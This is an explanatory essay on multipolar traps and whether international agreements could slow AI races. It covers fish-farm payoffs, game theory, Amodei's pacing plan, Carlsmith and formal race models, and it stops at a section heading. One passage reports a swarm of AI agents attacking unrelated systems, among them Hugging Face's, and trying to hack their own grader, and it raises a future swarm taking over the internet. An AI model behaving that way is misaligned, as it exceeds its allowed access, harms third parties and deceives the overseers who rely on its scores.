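# Multipolar traps and the case for international AI agreements

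## What a multipolar trap is

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party's best move leads to a result they all like less than joint restraint. The parties need not be malicious or foolish. Each may see the better outcome and still be unable to reach it alone. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, this result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. *Moloch*, an entry by Ruby and Ravid in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. All of them lose time and nobody ends up with more money, but a scientist who stopped alone would soon lose out to one who carried on.

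Since 2014, writers on AI have used the idea to argue that companies and states cannot slow AI development alone and so need an agreement. The kind of agreement that would help depends on what kind of trap they are in, if they are in one at all.

The word "multipolar" comes from international relations, where it describes a world with several great powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He used it to mean a world without one dominant power. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was reading the book in July 2014, and at the end of that month he published *Meditations on Moloch*, the essay that spread the phrase "multipolar trap". He named the trap after Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice who, in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, is the answer to the question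 of what makes civilization so cruel. Alexander chose the name because imagining a god in charge makes it clearer, by contrast, that nobody is. The name later appeared in the title of an AI paper, and Language Log traced it back to Alexander in *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's essay gives fourteen examples, from arms races to corporate welfare. The numerical example comes from his older *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water, each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

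If *m* farms have no filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *m* dollars, and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *m*.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 301 | $399 | $699 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Steve, the first farmer to disconnect, raises his earnings from $700 to $999. His neighbors notice and follow. At every row of the table, the next farm gains $299 by disconnecting, because it saves $300 on the filter and loses $1 to its own waste. (Alexander gives the gain as $300, which leaves out that dollar. His other figures are right.) The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so every disconnection lowers the farms' combined earnings by $700. Once 301 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. They still have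 no reason to reconnect, since a farm that did so would lose another $299. The disconnections continue until every farm earns nothing.

Steve then proposes a Filter Pact. Everybody signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the signatories start to drop out. Each farmer wants the pact to exist but would rather only the others signed it. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and uses force against anyone without a filter.

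### What a trap needs

The lake has four features that together make the trap: several independent parties, a private gain from defecting (polluting while others hold back), a cost that falls on everyone, and no one able to enforce restraint. Changing any one of them would remove the trap.

Suppose two companies buy 500 farms each. A company that switched off its filters would save $300 per farm each month but lose $500 per farm to its own waste, so it would keep them running whatever its rival did. The break-even point is 300 farms, so three companies of about equal size would keep the lake clean, while four would pollute it. If the farms had separate owners but a filter cost less than $1 a month, each owner would run one out of self-interest. If each farm's waste cost each of the others less than 30 cents a month, a thousand farms without filters would earn more than a thousand with them.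 And if someone could fine polluters more than $299 a month, no farm would disconnect its filter.

An enforcer needs authority over the competing parties. A government has that authority over fish farms inside its borders, but no one has it over governments. The same Slate Star Codex text uses climate talks as the example. Every major government calls global warming a priority, but at each conference rich and developing countries each want the other group to carry the burden. Alexander makes a similar point about a society that isolates itself and bans dangerous research. Outsiders that have not banned the research can still defeat or outcompete that society.

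### What holds traps back

Alexander names four forces that explain why life is not much worse, even though traps seem so common. The first is excess resources, which let a competitor devote some of what it has to art or kindness and still survive. The second is physical limits. A sect trying to outbreed its neighbors, for example, is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. The third is that firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot cut wages below what workers will accept, or quality below what buyers will accept. The fourth is coordination, by which he means any agreement backed by enforcement, from criminal law to the shunning of students who cheat.

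He expects technology to weaken all four. Machines need no sleep, and digital minds that can copy themselves would multiply as fast as the hardware allowed, which would remove the biological limit and use up the surplus. Once robots pick the coffee, the plantation no longer has to please people as workers, or as customers if they have no wages to spend. Better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without governing well. He grants that the internet helps people coordinate, but argues that coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the power, and a superintelligence would hold it instead. He relies on examples and thought experiments, and doesn't measure how strong any of the forces is or how fast it is fading.

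He hoped for a single superintelligence with human values, strong enough to permanently suppress all competition. The case for international agreements therefore uses the essay's account of the problem, but the essay's solution is close to the opposite of an agreement among equals.

An early reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objected that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change the picture. The lake example provides a rough test. A farmer who values a neighbor's dollar at five cents gains $299 by disconnecting his filter and does $999 of damage to others, which he weighs as about $50, so he still disconnects. He would have to value a neighbor's dollar at about 30 cents to keep the filter. If the filter cost only $50, five cents would be enough. Mild goodwill is much more likely to prevent a trap when the sacrifice is small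 compared with the harm it avoids.

### Four situations under one name

People use "multipolar trap" for at least four situations that game theorists and political scientists distinguish. The two easiest to confuse are the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt. They differ only in how each party ranks its two best outcomes.

| Outcome, for one party | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
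| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | second best | best |
| It defects, the other restrains | best | second best |
| Both defect | third | third |
| It restrains, the other defects | worst | worst |

That small difference changes the remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back means little unless something enforces it. In an assurance game, a party that trusts the other to hold back wants to hold back too. The obstacle is mistrust, and good information may be enough to remove it.

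The two can look the same from the outside. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with professional hockey players who didn't wear helmets even though a stick had just injured one player's brain. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made it a rule. Some players feared ridicule. If that was their only reason, they were in an assurance game, because nobody would have a reason to take his helmet off once everyone wore one. Others believed that helmets made them play worse. If so, each would gain by taking his off again, and the league would have to keep enforcing the rule. Schelling, an economist, thought the main division among such problems was between better outcomes that last without enforcement once people reach them or confidently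 expect them, and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice depend on the others'.

The tragedy of the commons is a multipolar trap over a shared resource. Each user gets the whole benefit of using more of it and bears only a fraction of the damage. The fish farms are an example, and so are the cod fishermen off Canada who kept fishing after warnings of collapse because competitors would have taken whatever they left. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave the problem its name. Dividing up the resource does not always help. Hardin, an ecologist, pointed out that private property favors pollution, since a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream may consider it a natural right to muddy the water flowing past. His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules with penalties that the users accept.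 However, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that managed a commons without a state to impose such rules.

In a security dilemma, the parties are afraid of each other. The political scientist Jervis (1978) described it as the situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. They respond, and the first state ends up no more secure than before. A state's good intentions today are not enough to reassure the others, because its leaders and values may change. How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on technology. If defending is easier than attacking, and if others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, two states can both be safe. The remedies therefore include limits on offensive weapons and visibly defensive postures, which have no equivalent for the fish farms. Having fewer parties also doesn't solve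 the problem as it did at the lake, where merging the farms into two companies reduced pollution because a large polluter suffers from its own waste. Two states are enough for an arms race, because each state's missiles endanger its rival rather than itself.

### How an agreement can open a trap

The most direct method is to change the payoffs. A $300 monthly fine on farms that don't run the filter would make filtering the better choice, as would a $300 monthly subsidy that covered the filter's running cost. The farms don't need a king to do this if they can jointly hire an inspector and bind themselves to pay. But the enforcer will have its own interests, and, as Alexander concedes, the institutions that keep others out of traps can fall into traps themselves.

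An agreement can also reveal what each party is doing. Schelling noted that enforcement usually depends on whether people can monitor individual choices or only the total. If the farmers can measure the total water used but not the flow through each pipe, they can tell how many are cheating but not which ones, so they can't fine anyone. Declarations are a poor substitute for monitoring. After the injury that opens Schelling's article, a player named Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see that he did not. In an assurance game, however, seeing that the others are holding back may be enough for a party to do the same.

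Finally, the parties can make their restraint conditional on one another's. Suppose the farms agree that if anyone disconnects, all of them will. Mike then earns $999 a month until the others react and nothing after that. If they take a month to react, he is $299 ahead at that point but $401 behind a month later, so detection has to be quick. Wikisum's summary of Jervis gives the same two routes to cooperation between states, which must be able either to bind themselves and their partners or to detect a defection early enough to respond. The threat also has to be believable, and on this lake it is not, because Mike's waste costs each neighbor $1 and carrying out the threat would cost each of them $699. It would be easier to believe among a few large parties, where one defection does real damage to the rest.

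An agreement can be worth joining even if it doesn't include everyone. Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than they would if everybody defected. On the lake, that group is 301 farms. Its members would each earn $1 a month instead of nothing, and the 699 outsiders would each earn $301. Because the outsiders would still do better in a fully clean lake, a second group of 301 could gain by forming, and then a third. The remaining 97 farms would each earn $903, so they would not gain by joining a pact that pays $700. Schelling's examples also show that whether restraint benefits the members can depend on how many members there are or on how many outsiders there are. A lighthouse pays for itself once enough shipowners share the cost, however many others use the light for free. In whaling, if enough vessels hunt without limit, the others will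 not benefit from restraint, however many of them practice it.

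## How the trap is used to argue for AI agreements

People who argue for AI agreements put companies or states in the place of the fish farms. Racing ahead is the equivalent of switching off a filter, and the polluted lake is a catastrophe that would strike everyone. Few writers set the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a risk of catastrophe, and the catastrophe would fall on everyone, whoever built the system.
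2. A company or state that moves faster than its rivals gains something for itself, such as revenue or military strength.
3. A party that slows down alone loses its position without removing the risk, because its rivals build the same systems soon afterwards.
4. Slowing down would make AI safer, because people would use the time to learn how to control it.
5. Rivals can agree to slow down together, and can check that everyone does, at a cost worth paying.

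The first four support the conclusion that restraint has to be joint, and that the parties must be able to check on one another if a party could gain by cheating. They don't show that such restraint is possible, so the argument also depends on the fifth.

All five premises are at least partly empirical, but some are harder to test than others. Company revenues give some direct evidence on whether speed pays. The claims about catastrophe and about the use of extra time are forecasts about systems that nobody has built. Whether slowing down alone only loses ground depends on how far behind the rivals are and how much they learn from the leader, and researchers can estimate both. The last premise combines a factual question, whether cheating would be detected, with a value judgment about the agreement's drawbacks.

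### From collaboration to prohibition

Bostrom made most of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He called the problem a "race dynamic", which exists when "one project fears being overtaken by another". The fear is enough to cause a race even when it is mistaken. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. Bostrom's remedy was early collaboration and a norm that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. For example, a firm might keep its profits up to some enormous ceiling and share everything above it. That would make coming first less valuable, so projects would have less reason to hurry.

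Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied the argument to existing AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They feared that competition would lead companies to spend too little on safety, and called this a "collective action problem", social scientists' term for a conflict between individual and group interests. They wanted companies to correct false beliefs about the race, work together on shared research problems and open themselves to oversight, none of which requires a treaty.

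In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described "an out-of-control race" and did not use the word "trap", but its conditions for the pause closely fit one. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. A few weeks later Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the labs' leaders were caught by Moloch, a name for the multipolar trap, and that outside pressure could help them all stop together.

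Tegmark also called the competition a "suicide race", which differs from the lake example because polluting the lake benefits the polluter. If winning the race kills the winner, a company that understood this would stop whatever its rivals did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take that view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say companies race because they don't believe this, or because each smaller step still looks safe and profitable. The book's title describes a shared catastrophe without using the language of traps, and the book calls for a worldwide halt under a treaty that governments would enforce with military strikes if necessary.

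The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It does not name or describe a trap, or otherwise explain why companies would not stop by themselves.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had not supported the pause in 2023, and he still thinks it "made little sense" then. He didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time, an objection that had little to do with the trap. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant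 deception or cyberattacks, so he compared studying their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. He now calls the models a gold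 mine for safety research and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- **One company.** Independent evaluators work inside each frontier AI company with access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Amodei wants governments to require it of them.
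- **The democracies.** Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so it needs government support.
- **The world.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

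Admitting evaluators comes before slowing down, on the premise that a company that slows down alone only loses ground. A company can admit evaluators before its rivals do because this barely slows it, while slowing down could make it lose its position. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already suggested a slowdown in June, provided that global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. An analysis from Fudan University concluded that both the United States and China would therefore have to take part.

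Amodei would also limit the slowdown, with American companies giving up no more than their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the same alignment risks, and even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

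In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", which runs counter to the trap because a careful company can lead its competitors to follow its example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His own account of hiring suggests that responsible practices can spread when they attract staff, but a company that copies its rival's evaluators may be much less willing to copy a delay in its next model. He concedes that leading the field, which makes the example more powerful, also speeds the field up.

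The size of the cap matters because people disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate hard. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two would do similar things if no agreement were possible, but Lifland would first try much harder to get one.

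### An easier game than it looks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, had taken up the same problem in March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026). He supports building the ability to slow down but objects to the assumption that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries. Each expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and otherwise a world order that it leads. If its rival builds it first, it expects a 60 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise a world order that the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and the resulting order falls somewhere between those two.

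A country that expects its rival to rush should rush as well. But if the rival is going to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position afterwards may not be worth that. Whether it is depends on how bad a rival-led world would be, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a world led by one's own country is worth 1. If both countries hold back, the resulting world is worth the average of one led by each country. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the value a country can expect under these assumptions.

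| Outcome | Chance of extinction | If a rival-led world is worth 0 | If a rival-led world is worth 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 10% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| It rushes, the rival restrains | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 55% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| It restrains, the rival rushes | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |

A country that thinks a rival-led world is no better than extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it values such a world half as much as one it leads itself, it is in an assurance game, where mistrust is the only obstacle to joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the country values a rival-led world one ninth as much as its own. Extinction risk alone therefore doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma. The percentages behind this comparison are illustrations, so they don't show which game the United States and China are playing.

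Carlsmith points out that in such a game, a country that declares its rival certain to defect, and races for that reason, may bring about the race it predicted. He also describes a situation worse than either game, in which a government doesn't believe in the danger. That government may rush ahead no matter what others do, and it wouldn't want joint restraint even if someone could guarantee it.

Carlsmith calls what Amodei's cap permits "burning a lead", which means that a front-runner uses its head start to work on safety. Nobody else has to agree, but the time lasts only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing to get a lead to burn. He therefore thinks restraint must become collective. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where a government already exists to solve such problems, than about agreements between countries. Better algorithms are harder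 to monitor than chips, and they make any compute that escapes an agreement steadily more powerful. He also worries that an agreement could concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground, and he accepts that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefit even while serious risk remains.

### Five conditions as a checklist

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper first posted in December 2025, lists five conditions as a more formal test of whether a situation is a trap. Frontier AI meets some of them more clearly than others.

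| Condition | Meaning | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several players | Each decides for itself, and none can solve the problem alone | True of companies. True of states if China would keep advancing after the United States slowed |
| Harm to others | Each player restrains or defects, and each defection hurts the rest | A shared catastrophe is such a harm, though speed is a matter of degree |
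| Dominance | Defecting pays more whatever the others do | True if a rival-led world is about as bad as extinction, false in an assurance game |
| Joint restraint is better | Every player does better if all restrain than if all defect | True if the danger is large enough, though players who dismiss it will not act on it |
| Difficult enforcement | Players lack an authority, good monitoring or a way to bind themselves | True between states, much less so within one country |

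Dasdan proves that dominance and the advantage of joint restraint are together enough to make universal defection the only equilibrium in a game played once. When the players are identical, both conditions are also necessary. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that they were necessary in all games, but the November 2026 revision corrects this with a two-player counterexample. One player gains by defecting whatever the other does, while the other would prefer to cooperate if the first did, and both end up defecting. A state that wants an agreement can therefore be trapped by a single rival that does not want one.

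Players who meet again and again can threaten, as the fish farms could, to defect forever once they catch a cheat. The threat deters a player if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv

where G is the immediate gain from cheating, v is how much better joint restraint is each period than universal defection, ψ is the chance of catching a cheat, and δ is the weight a player gives the next period relative to the present one. On the lake, G is $299 and v is $700. If the farmers always catch a cheat, the threat works as long as they give next month at least 30 percent of the weight of this month. If they catch one cheat in ten, they have to give it 81 percent.

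The formula holds only if the others carry out the threat, which the farmers would be reluctant to do, and only if there is a next period. If one defection can produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, punishment would come too late, so monitors would have to catch the defector before it finished the system.

Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of a trap when the payoff conditions hold, but he doesn't claim to have measured them. He also ranks coordination problems on a severity index, where governing transformative AI scores highest, above climate change and nuclear weapons. He calls the index heuristic, and it is based on ratings of how strongly each condition applies.

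### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted most of these premises in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that superintelligence would be dangerous and militarily decisive, and that a close race would leave little room for caution. He concluded that the United States needs a lead large enough to let it be cautious.

Anthropic has made both arguments. Its statement on the Paris AI summit listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" alongside the risks of AI. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration had not done enough to extend America's lead. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

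Supporters of an agreement and supporters of victory can therefore agree that AI is dangerous, that speed brings power and that a country that slows alone falls behind. They disagree about whether the rival would also hold back and keep doing so. The worse a country thinks losing would be, the surer it needs to be that the rival will hold back. With Carlsmith's percentages and the assumptions in the table, a country that values a rival-led world half as much as its own should hold back if it is more than 46 percent sure that the rival will. If it values that world a quarter as much, it needs to be 76 percent sure. If it values that world one ninth as much or less, no assurance is enough. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, the futures he fears include a "global totalitarian dictatorship". Someone who expects that from a rival's victory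 will reject inspections that would satisfy someone who expects only an unwelcome shift of power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead could mean better models, or more robots and factories, and one country might not have both. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discusses China. This objection is partly right, because winning the race wouldn't give a country an army of drones if nobody could control the system. But it doesn't answer Amodei's claim that China would be dangerous even if it avoided the alignment risks.

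Other writers question the argument's assumptions about the race. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a country that slows alone loses less ground than the argument assumes. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace progress by itself, points out that the need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake it. A lead may also be less useful than it seems. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action. In that case, the security dilemma gives the United States a selfish reason for restraint, since it could make itself safer by showing that it would not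 use powerful AI to threaten them.

Advocates of an agreement still have to show that one is possible. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes people who dismiss the idea as hopeless before giving it much thought. A commenter on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* says advocates need to work out who would run an international project, who would pay for it, and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process, because risks of the size Amodei describes would also affect countries outside a democratic alliance. That shared risk is a reason to include more countries, but a larger membership doesn't by itself make cheating easier to detect.

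### Arguments and motives

These texts show how people argue, but not why companies and states act as they do, because the same argument suits several motives. A company that feared a catastrophe would ask its rivals to accept a shared limit on the pace of AI development, and so would a leading company that wanted to keep its lead. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere and would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei means what he writes, but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, goes further and looks for self-deception in Amodei's essay, but readers can't settle that from the text either.

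A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements are. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf had written in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Even a company that sincerely believes it is in a trap might race just as hard for revenue if it had no rivals.

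## What formal models of an AI race show

A formal model of a race starts with assumptions about what each competitor wants, knows and can do, and derives what a self-interested competitor would choose. Such a model can show that certain assumptions lead to a trap, or that a small change to them removes it, but not that the assumptions describe the United States and China, or any two companies.

### Capability minus safety

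*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later ones extend or dispute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects whether the AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI works with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise causes a disaster.

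A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In Carlsmith's example, the country that saw no value in a rival-led world had an enmity of 1, and the country that valued such a world half as much as one it led itself had an enmity of 0.5.

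The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being reckless. If µ is 2, the most capable team possible is 2 points ahead of the least capable, and a team gains only 1 point by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the most reckless team wins.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less strange than it sounds, because an organization can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/µ points. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But if it does win, a disaster is now one point more likely, and each of *n* identical teams wins one time in *n*. The teams keep lowering their safety until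 the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If µ is at least as large as *e* × *n*, no team gains by going below complete safety.

Armstrong and his coauthors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
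| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, going from two bitterly opposed teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Each of the five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own risk-taking seldom harms it, while skimping on safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

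More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose they all know that the runner-up is 0.3 points behind the leader, and enmity is 1, meaning that a rival's success is worth nothing to a team. The runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just over 0.3 below the leader's, and it will do so as long as its AI would have any chance of working. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3. The runner-up would then have to drop every precaution to draw level, which would make a disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of a full point, it could have won with complete safety.

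Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own. More teams can also be safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

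Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research toward methods where skipping precautions gives little advantage. They also mention agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium. In their model, any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, and no team can decide against building the AI. The model therefore explains why competitors might take too few precautions. It is less relevant to the view that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, however slowly it is developed.

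### Leads, laggards and inspectors

If knowledge of a rival's progress is dangerous, inspections could be too, because they tend to reveal how far along each side is. Later work suggests that this worry applies mainly to highly "decisive" races, in which a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, since the tiniest lead wins for certain.

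A 2022 draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares races in which each side knows only its own capability with races in which both sides know both. Rivals with shared knowledge race harder if they find they are close and relax if they find they are far apart. The harmful effect, harder racing, is stronger only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part in who wins. When luck plays a larger part, shared knowledge often makes the race safer.

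The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a losing team's badly controlled system could do great harm too. This makes the race more dangerous, because the losers tend to be teams that fell behind and cut corners on safety, and because each side has a reason to leave safety to the other.

These results concern knowledge of a rival's capability, not knowledge of whether it is keeping an agreement. An inspector could report only that a country was within an agreed limit, without revealing how close it was to overtaking anyone. Armstrong and his coauthors also note in a footnote that secrecy about capability can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

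*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state either deploys a version of it or waits to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. Both consider a disaster worse than losing.

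In these models, making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Slightly above that figure, the trailing state may hold back, and above about 20 percent the leader may too. An invention that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall danger, because the states would respond by taking more chances. Once a technology is safe enough that both states deploy it anyway, further improvements reduce the danger. The case for slowing down depends on people using the extra time to make AI safer. This result suggests that an agreement may also have to stop rivals from responding to safer technology by moving faster.

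They also find that narrowing the lead can raise or lower the danger, depending on the laggard. A laggard tends to wait if it has no real chance of winning or could live with its rival's victory, so the danger rises if it catches up. A hostile laggard that is only slightly behind gambles, so the danger falls if it catches up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck don't need to cheat and those far behind have given up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. People who played a simplified AI race also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

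This complicates Amodei's plan to protect an American lead while slowing down. A large lead would improve safety if the rival could tolerate losing, but a small lead over a rival that expects to be dominated could be worse than no lead. His plan depends on China being far enough behind for America to slow down, and he describes the consequences of losing in terms that suggest high enmity on at least one side.

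Regulation doesn't always help either. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled a population of developers who gradually adopt whichever strategy pays best. When someone can achieve supremacy soon, developers who ignore safety win, but this leaves society worse off than careful development would only at some levels of risk. If the risk is low enough, the faster, less careful route is better for everyone, and forcing developers to be careful gives up benefits for little protection. When supremacy is far off, society would even gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. A regulator would therefore need to know how dangerous the technology is and how long the race will last.

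### One race, three games

The models so far treat safety as a matter of degree, but the dispute over treaties is usually about a starker choice between racing and holding back. A small example shows how much depends on the risk.

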